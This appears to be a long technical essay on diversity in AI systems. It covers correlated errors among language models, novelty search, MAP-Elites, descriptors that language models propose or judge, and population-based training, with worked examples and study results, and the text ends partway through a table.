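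Their mistakes are less independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models. On the first set, sharing a company added about 2 percentage points to the agreement, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added more than 5. The best models, which would be the most desirable members of a committee, therefore tend to be the least independent.

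The study also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. In the simulation, about 20% received none, though some of them may have been a poor fit for the job.

Random choice is a lenient baseline, since wrong options are rarely equally tempting. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) adds that models favour options in certain positions, and that flawed questions may account for some shared errors. If the answer key is wrong, two models that answer correctly will appear to share an error. Allowing for these effects should lower the 60% figure but is unlikely to remove the problem, which persisted after Tieman and Markou's correction.

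*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern among models that judged which of two responses was better. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different providers correlated at 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with an open-weight one reduced the correlation to 0.07, but the open-weight judges were less accurate. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. But the human range comes from other research, and a surprising event pushes everyone's errors in the same direction, so some of the gap may come from the choice of questions.

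### One-word answers from 105 models

Parikh put 96 requests to 105 models from more than twenty developers, usually eight times each. Each request called for one word where many would do, such as the name of a tree. The census counted exact matches, so it needed neither embeddings nor an answer key. Oak made up 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools. When the request was just to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". In 28 of the 96 categories, a single word made up at least 80% of the answers.

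People's answers vary more than the models' do. In 20 categories for which psychologists had collected lists from American students, the most common answer made up 36% of the students' first responses and 69% of the models' answers. The students were a narrow group, and a broader sample would probably have varied more. Word frequency doesn't explain the models' agreement, since choosing among their answers in proportion to how common each word is would give the favourite only 12% on average.

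Even the models that didn't answer "ketchup" when asked for a condiment mostly agreed with each other, and 91% of their answers were "mustard". Some models did have steady preferences of their own. Claude Fable 5, for example, chose gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit all eight times. A steady preference where nothing favours one answer over another is a prior, if a trivial one, so Fable 5 shows that separately trained models can have different priors. Other models only scattered more widely around the usual favourite, which is sampling noise. WizardLM-2 looked unusual at a temperature of 1 but gave some of the most conventional answers when Parikh set the temperature to 0.

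Parikh also tested open models at successive stages of training. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers matching the most common answer across the 105 models rose from 23% after pre-training to 54% after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate chosen examples. Reinforcement learning then changed little. Part of the rise came from the model learning to answer questions at all. Before fine-tuning, it already ranked the common answer above the other leading candidates in 68% of categories, and fine-tuning did not raise that share. Lighter fine-tuning might therefore make a model's answers more varied, but changing which answers it ranks highest may require changing what it learns in pre-training.

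## Novelty search and MAP-Elites

Much of quality-diversity research descends from novelty search and MAP-Elites. Novelty search selects candidates only for being different, while MAP-Elites also selects for quality. In both methods, a researcher chooses a behaviour descriptor, a list of measurements of what a candidate does, and the search uses it to decide whether two candidates differ. The researcher therefore chooses what will vary, whereas no one makes that choice when variety comes from different seeds or different developers.

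### Why an objective can mislead

Ordinary evolutionary search keeps the candidates closest to the goal, on the assumption that they are the best starting points for further progress. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), Lehman and Stanley proposed leaving the goal out of selection. They gave a fuller account in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011).

Lehman and Stanley call an objective deceptive when following it leads the search away from the stepping stones it needs, which are intermediate results that lead to later ones even though they don't look like progress. They illustrate this with a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull a finger out of each end. To escape, the person has to push their fingers together first. A search that scored each attempt by the distance between the fingers would reject this stepping stone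 every time.

Learning to walk has the same difficulty. Nearly all random controllers for a two-legged robot make it fall over at once. If fitness is the distance covered, the search may favour controllers that make the robot lunge as far forward as possible before it falls. A controller that swings the legs rhythmically could be a better start, but the search discards it if the robot falls after a shorter distance.

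### The novelty score and the archive

Novelty search replaces fitness with a measure of how unusual a candidate's behaviour is. The score is the average distance from its behaviour to the k most similar behaviours on record:

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) ÷ k.

The record consists of the current population and an archive of earlier candidates. Suppose the descriptor is a single number, the recorded behaviours are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and k is 2. A candidate at 2.5 is 0.5 from each of its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 0.5. A candidate at 7 is 3 from the behaviour at 10 and 4 from the one at 3, so it scores 3.5 and has a better chance of producing offspring.

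Scores change as the archive grows. If the behaviour at 7 enters the archive, a candidate at 7.5 will score 1.5 instead of 3.5. The archive also discourages the search from going back and forth between the same regions, which could happen if the search compared candidates only with the current population.

In their first experiments, Lehman and Stanley set k to 15 and archived any candidate whose score exceeded a threshold. They lowered the threshold by 5% if 2,500 evaluations passed without an addition, and raised it by 20% if more than four candidates entered in that time. When they later capped the archive at 250 entries and overwrote the oldest, novelty search still solved their hard maze in all 40 runs.

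### Mazes and walking robots

Lehman and Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through mazes. The robot could sense nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal. Dead ends near the goal made the mazes deceptive, because a robot had to move away from the goal to get around them. Objective-based search scored each robot by how close to the goal it finished. Novelty search used only the robot's final position as the descriptor. A third version selected parents at random. All three started with simple networks and used the same variation operator, which gradually added units and connections.

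| Task | Novelty search | Objective-based search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze, runs solved | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze without two outer walls, runs solved | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |
| Two-legged walking, average distance | 4.04 m | 2.88 m | – |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, compared with 56,334 for objective-based search. On the hard maze, objective-based search did no better than choosing parents at random.

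For the walking task, the descriptor recorded the position of the robot's centre of mass once a second for up to 15 seconds. The best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8 for the objective-based search. The two searches also tended to find different ways of moving. About 80% of the novelty runs produced a rhythmic gait, while more than 40% of the objective-based runs ended with a controller that took fewer than four steps.

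The success of novelty search depends on which differences the descriptor captures. In one variation on the hard maze experiment, Lehman and Stanley used distance to the goal as the descriptor, so two robots in opposite corners counted as the same if they were equally far from the goal. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

Final position is also a poor guide to strategy. Two robots that reach the same spot by different routes have the same descriptor, and two that follow walls in the same way have different descriptors if they stop in different places. In another experiment, the descriptor recorded 200 positions along the route, and novelty search still solved the hard maze without a significant loss of speed. But even a complete route doesn't show how the network chose it.

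Novelty search also does not reward improving a solution once it has found one. If the descriptor ignores speed, a robot that reaches the goal slowly is as novel as one that reaches it quickly. Paolo, Coninx and colleagues (2021) note in *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* that novelty search tends to produce solutions that perform poorly when later scored on a task.

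### Uniform coverage and its limits

In *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective*, Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) report that novelty search behaves, in the long run, like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space. Candidates in crowded regions score poorly and those in sparse regions score well, so new candidates fill the gaps until the density is roughly even. They derived this result from a model of the search and found the model consistent with a standard novelty search experiment.

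Covering behaviour space evenly is hard to achieve in other ways, because a search can choose only a candidate's genome (the numbers that specify it, such as the weights of its network), not its behaviour. Random genomes tend to bunch together in behaviour space. For example, far more networks leave a maze robot stuck near its starting point than take it to a distant corner.

Novelty search continues to favour genomes with more varied offspring after it has filled the space of behaviours. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, measured this variety in a maze task and a task in which a robotic arm pushes a ball. They made 5,000 mutated copies of each genome and counted how many of 2,500 regions the copies reached. Over 1,000 generations of novelty search, the offspring kept covering more of the space, and more evenly. Behaviours are never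 spread perfectly evenly, so genomes whose offspring move easily around the space keep an advantage. Such genomes could be useful if the task changes.

Uniform coverage is less helpful when most of the space is irrelevant. If one behaviour in a thousand solves the problem, uniform sampling takes about a thousand attempts on average to find a solution. If the space becomes a thousand times larger and all the added behaviours are useless, it takes about a million. This probably explains the poor result in the maze without two outer walls, where a robot could always do something new by wandering in a slightly different direction. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) likewise warns that novelty search can perform poorly if the behaviour space is vast or includes dimensions unrelated to the task.

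The 200-position descriptor contained 400 numbers and caused no difficulty, so the number of measurements is not the whole problem. The walls still restricted where the robot could go, and the search tried simple networks before complex ones.

One remedy is to have a person pick out the novelties worth pursuing. In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2013), the user watched a set of maze robots, selected promising ones, and could then request a short novelty search or a short objective-based one. This combination outperformed novelty search alone by a factor of three to four. Human judgement clearly helped, but the experiment doesn't establish that the judge had to be human.

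### How MAP-Elites works

MAP-Elites looks for the best candidate of every kind. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, give the full procedure. The researcher first chooses a fitness score and one or more descriptors, then divides the range of each descriptor into intervals. The intervals form a grid of cells, and each cell can hold one candidate, its elite. After placing some random candidates in the grid, the search repeats four steps:

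1. Select an elite at random, with every occupied cell equally likely.
2. Vary it, usually by mutation, to make a new candidate. (Later versions may use gradients or a language model for this step.)
3. Evaluate the new candidate's fitness and its descriptor.
4. Place it in the cell that matches its descriptor if that cell is empty or has a less fit elite. Otherwise, discard it.

A candidate therefore competes only with the occupant of its own cell. The grid is both the population and the archive. A weak elite in an unusual cell is as likely to become a parent as the best candidate in the grid.

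Mouret and Clune suggest applying MAP-Elites to chess programs, among other uses, with the percentage of games won as fitness and aggressiveness as a descriptor. Suppose aggressiveness is the percentage of moves that capture a piece or give check. Cell A covers 0 to 10%, B 10 to 20%, C 20 to 30%, and D 30 to 40%. The search begins with three random programs, then makes three more by mutation.

| Program | Parent | Captures and checks | Games won | Outcome |
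|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 12% | 30% | Accepted in B, which was empty |
| 2 | none | 14% | 20% | Rejected, weaker than program 1 |
| 3 | none | 27% | 25% | Accepted in C, which was empty |
| 4 | Program 1 | 8% | 15% | Accepted in A, which was empty |
| 5 | Program 3 | 22% | 22% | Rejected, weaker than program 3 |
| 6 | Program 4 | 16% | 45% | Accepted in B, replaces program 1 |

Program 4 wins fewer games than any other program in the table, so a search for the highest win rate would probably have discarded it. MAP-Elites kept it because no other program was so cautious, and its offspring became the strongest of all.

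Coverage here means the share of cells filled. Three of the four cells have an elite, so coverage is 75%. Mouret and Clune count only the cells that can be filled, so if no program could land in cell D, they would put coverage at 100%. The QD-score is the sum of the elites' fitness values, which is 15 + 45 + 25 = 85. It rises when the search fills a cell or improves an elite. But a single program that won 85% of its games would give the same QD-score with only 25% coverage, so the two figures are best read together.

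Both figures depend on the grid. If the grid had used intervals of 5% instead of 10%, the search would have rejected only program 2 of the same six programs. The QD-score would have been 137 and coverage five cells out of eight, or 62.5%, even though the programs were no more varied. Researchers can compare searches fairly only by scoring them on the same grid.

A full grid doesn't guarantee different strategies either. All six chess programs could use the same method to choose moves and differ only in how many points they give for a capture. MAP-Elites would correctly classify them as playing differently, but the differences might be only in style.

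### Stepping stones between cells

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that took eight pixels as input and had to detect whether there was an object on both the left and the right. The descriptors were the networks' total connection cost and how far they divided into separate modules. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites filled more cells and found better networks for each cell than an ordinary evolutionary search, random sampling, or an earlier method that combined novelty search with competition among neighbours.

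More surprisingly, MAP-Elites found a better single network than the ordinary search, which aimed only to find the best one. In the elites' family trees, most parents were fairly close to their offspring on the grid, but over many generations a line of descent often crossed several distant regions. This suggests that MAP-Elites did better because the best network of one type could lead to a better network of another type. Mouret and Clune describe the paper as a preliminary draft with data subject to change, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

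### The damaged robot

The best-known use of MAP-Elites is to prepare a robot for unforeseen damage. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, worked with a six-legged robot whose gait depended on 36 numbers. The descriptor was the share of time each leg spent on the ground, with five levels per leg, giving 15,625 cells. Fitness was walking speed. In about two weeks on one computer, the search tried 40 million gaits on a simulated, undamaged robot and filled about 13,000 cells.

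When the real robot is damaged, it tries the gait that the map predicts will be fastest. It then uses the result to correct the predictions for that gait and similar ones. For example, suppose the map predicts 0.30 metres per second for a gait and the robot reaches only 0.05, a shortfall of 0.25. If the method gives a neighbouring gait a similarity of 0.8, it lowers that gait's prediction by 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, perhaps from 0.28 to 0.08. A very different gait keeps its prediction of 0.22 and becomes a better choice for the next trial. The choice also depends on how uncertain each prediction is. The robot stops when a gait it has tested reaches at least 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait.

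Cully's team tested the robot with one leg shortened, one leg unpowered, one leg missing, and two legs missing. Using a standard hand-designed gait, the robot walked at 0.24 metres per second when intact but at only 0.03 to 0.05 when damaged. With the map, its median speed after adaptation was between 0.17 and 0.24, depending on the damage. Adapting typically took about a minute and eight trials. A robotic arm also recovered from 14 kinds of joint damage, usually in less than 30 seconds.

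These results are good evidence that the stored gaits were different methods of walking that failed under different conditions, and did not differ only in appearance. The search used only an undamaged robot, so the damage tested the gaits under conditions that had played no part in choosing them. When the robot lost a leg, the gaits in large areas of the map stopped working, but some that made little use of that leg remained fast.

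The robot gained both from having alternatives and from having a simpler way to search through them. The hand-designed gait was a weak baseline because it couldn't adapt. In a stronger comparison, a similar trial-and-error method without the map found no working controller, but it had to search through 36 numbers, while the map reduced the problem to six.

Cully and colleagues call the map a prior because it contains the robot's expectations about each gait before any physical trial. This fits the sense of the word used here, but the whole map is a single prior covering thousands of gaits. It gives a robot one set of expectations and many strategies to choose from, so a group of robots with copies of the same map would all try the same gait first.

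### Different behaviour from similar genomes

Elites that behave differently may still have similar genomes. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, compared the genomes of the elites that MAP-Elites found in three tasks. They expected the elites to occupy a small part of genome space, which they call the elite hypervolume, because good solutions often need the same components, just as birds in very different habitats all have wings and lungs. For instance, a controller that keeps a robot balanced is useful for almost any gait.

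They used two measures, spread and similarity. Spread is the average distance from each elite's genome to the nearest other one. Similarity is 1 minus the average distance between all pairs of genomes. Both use distances scaled so that the largest possible distance is 1. When spread is low, high similarity means that the elites form one tight cluster, while low similarity suggests several separate clusters.

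As the search went on, spread fell in all three tasks. Similarity rose in two of them, a mathematical function of 100 numbers and a robotic arm with 12 joints. The elites in these tasks gathered in one region of the genome space, even though their descriptors covered a wide range of behaviours.

The design of the two tasks partly explains this result. In the mathematical task, the descriptor was the first two of the genome's 100 numbers. The formula implies that the best solution for any pair of values needs at most two other nonzero numbers, so a perfect search would fill the grid with genomes identical in 96 of their 100 numbers. In the arm task, fitness was higher when the joint angles were close to one another, which also made the genomes more similar.

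The third task, the six-legged robot, was the exception. Spread fell there too, but similarity did not keep rising, and Vassiliades and Mouret conclude that the elites seem to form several clusters. The robot's gaits may therefore be built in several different ways, each with many variations. This task is the most realistic of the three and the most encouraging for anyone who hopes to engineer variety.

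Distance between genomes is an imperfect measure of how much strategies differ. Two very different genomes can both leave a robot standing still, and a small change to one number can turn a walk into a fall. Still, the study shows that varied behaviour is weak evidence of varied construction. Someone who wants systems with different internal methods has to measure those methods or test for their consequences, as the damaged robot did.

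Vassiliades and Mouret used the similarities to speed up the search. Their variation operator picks a second elite at random and tends to move the parent's genome along the line between the two. New candidates are then more likely to land where good solutions already lie. The elites may become even more similar in construction, however, because the search explores other regions less.

### Alternatives to a fixed grid

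A regular grid becomes impractical as the descriptor gets longer. Five levels for each of six legs require 15,625 cells, but a descriptor with 60 measurements would need more than a billion billion cells even with two levels each. The researcher must also know the range of each measurement in advance, and some cells may correspond to impossible behaviour.

One alternative is to choose a fixed number of well-spaced points in the descriptor space and assign each candidate to the nearest. This limits the number of regions, called Voronoi cells, but the researcher still has to set the boundaries of the space. Cluster-Elites moves the points to follow the solutions the search finds. A third approach replaces the cells with a minimum distance between archived candidates, though the right distance varies from task to task.

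*Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) scores each candidate by its average distance to the k nearest candidates that are fitter than it is, without using cells or a minimum distance. The fittest candidate has an infinite score, so it always survives. Any other candidate can survive by being so fit that few others are fitter, or by being unlike the ones that are.

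Suppose that k is 2 and that the population has four candidates with a single descriptor:

| Candidate | Descriptor | Fitness | Distances to the nearest fitter candidates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 10 | none | infinite |
| Q | 3 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 9 | 5 | 6 and 7 | 6.5 |
| S | 2.5 | 4 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |

If there is room for two, the search keeps P and R. Q is fitter than R, but it behaves almost like P, which is even fitter. Ordinary novelty search would ignore fitness, and an ordinary evolutionary search would keep P and Q.

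Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues compared the methods on simulated robots, running each experiment ten times and scoring every method on a separate random grid. Dominated novelty search had a significantly higher QD-score and coverage than MAP-Elites on a two-legged walking task and a four-legged task with obstacles. In each of these tasks, some behaviours were impossible. When they removed the obstacles from the four-legged task, MAP-Elites' regular grid suited the space well and the two methods performed about equally. Dominated novelty search doesn't need preset boundaries, but the researcher still has to choose k.

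In a maze task, the descriptors recorded several positions along the robot's route, and dominated novelty search beat MAP-Elites at every descriptor length tested. It also worked with descriptors that a neural network learned during the search, whose range nobody could know beforehand. These results make it more practical to select for differences in the route a robot takes as well as where it ends up.

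## Who decides which differences count

A diversity search spreads candidates along its descriptors and ignores every other difference. Suppose two programs are candidates for the archive of chess programs sorted by how often they capture or give check. Program A counts the pieces and looks several moves ahead, while program B evaluates each position with a neural network and never looks ahead. Both capture or give check on 14% of their moves, so they belong in the same cell. MAP-Elites keeps only the best candidate in each cell, so if A wins 46% of its games and B wins 45%, it discards B.

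The same search would keep program C, a copy of A that overvalues captures. C wins only 30% of its games, but it captures or gives check on 24% of its moves, which puts it in an empty cell. The archive now holds two programs that choose moves the same way and has lost the one that chose differently. If looking ahead gives even a slight advantage at every level of aggressiveness, a search with a thousand cells could end with a thousand versions of A.

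The loss might show only later, for instance in endgames where the winning plan is longer than A can look ahead. A second descriptor, such as the number of positions examined per move, would have put A and B in different cells, but someone would have had to know before the search began that it mattered.

### The designer's beliefs

In *Agent Spaces*, Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021) turn this problem into a general objection to novelty search. They write that its exploration, its diversity and the reward it finally reaches "all rely on the beliefs of the practitioner". Lehman and Stanley had advised researchers to fit the measure of behaviour to each problem. Raisbeck and colleagues reply that this makes it nearly impossible to separate the algorithm's contribution from the user's. The objection applies equally to MAP-Elites, because a person also chooses its grid.

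In 2014, *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* warned that experimenters may not know which traits a search should explore. It proposed that they list only the robots and objects in a task and the properties that can change. Experimenters still decide what goes on the list, but a program computes standard features from it, such as the average distance between two groups. In three simulated tasks for teams of robots, these features worked about as well as hand-made ones.

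Raisbeck and colleagues discuss a more general measure, which they call primitive behaviour. A researcher picks a set of situations and compares what two agents, a and b, do in each:

distance(a, b) = sum over situations s of wₛ × (difference between a's action and b's action in s),

where wₛ is the weight given to situation s. For chess, this could mean showing two programs the same 1,000 positions and counting how often they choose different moves. That would probably separate A from B without anyone having thought of look-ahead. But as Raisbeck and colleagues acknowledge, someone still picks the situations and the weights. Two programs that choose the same moves for different reasons would also count as identical.

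I don't think any measure could escape the objection completely.

A measure that counted every difference would treat two networks trained from different seeds as two ways of thinking, just because their weights differ. Someone or something therefore has to choose which differences count, and the question is whether anything can improve on the designer's first guess. Most experiments on this question date from 2021 to 2023, and the language models in them were far weaker than today's.

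### Compressing what the sensors record

AURORA, an algorithm for robots, learns its descriptor from raw data instead of using one chosen by a designer. In *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, Grillotti and Cully (2021) used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then approximately rebuilds the input from them. These numbers, which AURORA uses as the descriptor, must capture the main ways the inputs vary for the network to rebuild them well.

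In two of the three simulated tasks, the input was a colour picture of the scene at the end of a run, stored as 12,288 numbers. In the third, a robotic arm pushed a puck around a table, and the input was the puck's position at 50 moments. The output, used as the descriptor, was usually ten numbers. AURORA searches with these descriptors for a while, retrains the autoencoder on the contents of the archive, recalculates every descriptor and starts searching again.

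Over 20 runs of each task, AURORA covered the possible final positions almost as fully as a search hand-coded to use final position as its descriptor. It also found variety that the hand-coded search was not designed to keep. In the puck task, AURORA's archive had more varied paths to each final position. Its six-legged robots finished in a wider range of orientations, and in some runs they learned to roll onto their backs. The extra variety in the puck task came with lower energy efficiency in AURORA's best solutions for each final position.

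Compression can preserve differences that nobody specified, if they appear in the recorded data. An autoencoder trained on chess moves might find a style that no one had named, but it would miss differences in how players chose the same moves. Compression also favours whatever varies most in the data, which may be irrelevant to the task.

Later work on AURORA has had mixed results. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) reports that AURORA performed only slightly worse than MAP-Elites with predefined descriptors. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) still describes the need to define features in advance as a key limitation of the field, and presents AURORA as a way round it. In one comparison, however, AURORA did much worse than descriptors learned from judgements of similarity.

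### Asking which two are more alike

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, made that comparison. Their method shows a judge three candidates and asks which of the last two is more like the first. It learns to turn each candidate into two numbers, so that candidates the judge considers similar end up close together. The training penalty for each answer is

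max(0, m + distance to the similar one − distance to the other),

where m is a safety margin. Suppose m is 0.5, and the candidate that the judge called similar is 0.9 away while the other is 0.6 away. The penalty is 0.8. If training moves them to 0.3 and 0.9, the penalty falls to zero. The method asks for new judgements as the search finds better candidates, because the early ones tend to be poor examples.

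On a simulated robotic arm with ten joints, the new method's final archive covered 59.9% of the cells, compared with 19% to 20% for AURORA and 79.5% for a search with the true descriptor. Counting every solution found during the search, the new method covered 77.3% and AURORA between 54% and 63%. In a maze, the final archives were much closer, at 27.2% for the new method and 21% to 24% for AURORA, and both were far below the 52.6% reached with the true descriptor.

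However, no person judged the arms or the maze robots. A program answered the questions by measuring the distance between final positions, the same property the researchers used to score coverage. The method therefore received hints about the right answer that AURORA did not. The experiment shows that a search can recover a known descriptor from comparisons, but it does not show that human judgement picks out the differences that matter.

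Ding and colleagues used human data in a second experiment, on image generation. The comparisons came from a model trained on people's judgements of about 20,000 sets of three images. In a blind study, users found the resulting images more diverse than a standard selection 66.7% of the time, and less diverse 24.8% of the time. For a prompt about a bear in a national park, the images varied in the size of the bear and the type of landscape. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that a similar method produced descriptors that matched human requirements much better than ones learned from data alone.

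People can respond to differences they couldn't express in a formula, but only if they can see them. Someone who watched programs A and B play might well call them alike. The method also depends on human perception to define variety, although the image experiment suggests that a fixed set of judgements can be reused for many searches.

### A language model as the judge

In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) used a language model to judge both how texts differed and how good they were. They ran MAP-Elites on short texts, such as stories about a spy and a politician. One language model wrote each new story after seeing examples from the archive. Another read it and answered questions such as whether it was a romance or a horror story. They used the probabilities of its answers to place the story in one of 20 intervals between the two genres. The same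 model estimated quality by answering a yes-or-no question.

The search clearly beat simpler ways of prompting when the judging model scored the texts, but the difference was smaller when human readers rated them. The search had a QD-score of 0.772 based on human ratings, compared with 0.767 for a method that kept reusing the same three examples, and readers rated the simpler method's texts slightly higher on average. They read only five texts from each set, so the comparison is rough.

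In a poetry experiment, GPT-4 wrote the poems, sorted them into five genres and five tones, and rated them out of ten. An evolutionary search had a QD-score of 130 out of a possible 250, compared with 76 for 200 poems written without guidance and 99 for repeated rewrites of one poem. But asking for a random genre and tone each time did about as well as the best version of the search. Once someone has named the categories, a capable model may not need an evolutionary search to fill them.

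The researchers chose the categories, so the judge took over only the measurement. Bradley and colleagues note that a search for different genres would not also explore first-person and third-person narration unless someone asked for it. When the descriptor was which character was the hero, the spy or the politician, many of the stories neglected how the two interacted.

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) leaves more of the choice to a language model, which it uses as a model of interestingness. The paper argues that trivial variations can satisfy any fixed formula for novelty. The researchers instead gave the language model a list of tasks that a learning agent could already do, and asked which other tasks people would find interesting to learn next. If the model called a task boring, the system multiplied that task's chance of selection by 0.001.

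They tested this in a simplified version of the game Minecraft. They mixed 15 tasks they considered interesting with 90 repetitive ones, such as collecting more pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely hard ones. Agents learned better when the model guided their choice of tasks than when they chose at random or only by how fast they were improving. This was a fairly easy test of the model's judgment, because the researchers had created the repetitive tasks by changing a number. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extended the idea to tasks that a model invents, comparing each one with the most similar tasks in the archive before accepting it.

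### Letting a model propose the descriptors

Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026), in *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, had a language model, GPT-4o, write the descriptors. They gave it a task in ordinary language, such as "Grasp the mug", and a list of what the simulator could measure. GPT-4o proposed four moments, such as the gripper's first contact with the mug, and four quantities, such as the gripper's position. Pairing each moment with each quantity gave 16 descriptors. GPT-4o also wrote the test for success and three possible fitness scores, and the system kept the score that produced the most successes in a short trial.

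The search kept a separate grid for each descriptor, and every candidate competed in all of them. This reduces the problem with programs A and B, because a candidate that loses its place in one grid can survive in another.

To check the variety, the researchers placed the successful movements in a grid using an expert-written descriptor. An expert also wrote the test for which movements counted as successes. The table gives the average number of cells filled over five runs.

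| Task | Expert's descriptor | GPT-4o, single descriptor | GPT-4o, 16 descriptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a mug | 5.8 | 140.5 | 375.5 |
| Open a drawer | 113.2 | 97.0 | 334.4 |
| Turn on a tap | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Push a mug | 109.8 | 137.6 | 140.6 |

Surprisingly, the expert's descriptor lost on its own grid. Garrabé and colleagues explain that expert descriptors often capture useful differences but leave a search with few early successes to build on. The grids defined by the model's descriptors filled quickly and provided more starting points. In longer runs, the researchers expect the expert's descriptor to overtake the single descriptor from GPT-4o. Results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 180.5 cells on the grasping task.

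The study did not include a search with several expert-written descriptors, so some of the advantage may come from having 16 grids rather than from GPT-4o's choices. The search also had little room to find deep differences, because every candidate was a starting position for the gripper followed by one straight movement. It could find many ways to grasp a mug, but it could not find new methods for working out how to grasp one.

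### Blind spots that judge and candidate share

Using language models to judge language models risks circularity. A judge that learned from much the same text as the candidates may share their assumptions and overlook a difference that the text rarely mentions. The archive could then look full even though every candidate in it made the same mistake.

Some evidence suggests that the judges are reliable. In the study by Bradley and colleagues, the model agreed with a human reader about a text's category 73% of the time, as often as two readers agreed. Where both readers agreed, the model matched them 82% of the time. But the readers were co-authors and selected colleagues, and they were sorting texts into categories that people had already named, such as romance. Agreement on such categories is little evidence of how well a model judges differences that nobody has thought to look for.

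The robot study is better evidence against complete circularity because a simulator measured the movements and the check used an expert's descriptor. The differences the model proposed led to physical variety that an expert would recognise. Essays and proofs are harder to check this way because they have no equivalent of a gripper's position.

Other results support the worry. Bradley and colleagues found that the judge's quality scores followed human ratings over most of the range but not at the very top, where the search may have found phrasing that the judge rated highly and people did not. An embedding model was a worse judge, giving high scores to texts that nearly repeated the task description. Tieman and Markou found that embedding distance between language models did not predict whether they would fail independently.

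*Concept-Guided Prompting Strategies Increase Diversity in LLM-Generated Recipe Populations* (Farmer, 2026) tested whether a model could make its own output more varied without a judge. The model proposed 100 themes, then wrote ten recipes for each. By Farmer's measure, these recipes covered 47.0% of the semantic space, compared with 35.1% when the model saw a list of its earlier titles and 13.1% when it answered the same request repeatedly. The average distance between two themed recipes was 0.564, below the 0.671 for 168 recipes by people, though the human recipes kept their original formatting, which may have made them look more varied. A model's own categories can therefore add variety, although Farmer tested only one task and used an embedding model to measure the results.

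Bradley and colleagues suggest using several judges, in the hope that their blind spots are uncorrelated. This looks optimistic, because the errors of leading judges from different providers have a correlation of 0.42. If the formula for averaging correlated answers applies, five such judges are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones.

A more direct test, which none of these experiments ran, would check whether a judge that hasn't seen the results rates equally accurate candidates as more different when they fail on different problems. A search can also avoid the judge's opinion by using the results as the descriptor, so that two candidates differ if they solve different problems, but then someone has to choose the problems.

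## Training populations of agents

MAP-Elites and similar algorithms mostly make new candidates by mutation, which becomes slow when each candidate is a neural network with millions of weights. Reinforcement learning adjusts all the weights at once in the direction that should raise the reward, and researchers have applied it to populations of agents. The best-known results date from 2017 to 2023. The latest result, from October 2026, extends the approach to language models.

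### Population-based training

A training run depends on hyperparameters, which are settings that training doesn't adjust by itself. One of them, the learning rate, controls how far each update moves the weights. Developers often train many networks with different hyperparameters and keep the best, which wastes compute on the poor settings. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, had the networks share their progress during training instead. One version of the procedure works as follows:

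1. Start several learners with different random weights and hyperparameters.
2. Train each one for a while, in parallel.
3. Measure how well each one performs.
4. If a learner is in the bottom 20%, replace its weights and hyperparameters with those of a random learner from the top 20%.
5. Multiply each copied hyperparameter by either 1.2 or 0.8, then go back to step 2.

A copied learning rate of 0.0010 would become 0.0012 or 0.0008. The best settings often change during training, and the population's settings can change with them. In machine translation, the population's learning rate rose sharply and then decayed, much like the schedule experts had tuned by hand.

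On 15 levels of a 3D game environment, the best agent from a population of 40 averaged 106% of human performance, while the best of 40 agents trained separately with random hyperparameters averaged 93%. Population training also improved performance on Atari games, from 147% to 181%. In both cases, the procedure returns the best model and discards the rest of the population.

### How copying removes ancestors

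Suppose five learners, A to E, start separately. After each round of training, the worst learner copies the best. The table shows each learner's score before copying and the letter of the founder it descends from.

| Round | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learner 3 | Learner 4 | Learner 5 | Founders left after copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, 10 | B, 14 | C, 12 | D, 9 | E, 11 | A, B, C, E |
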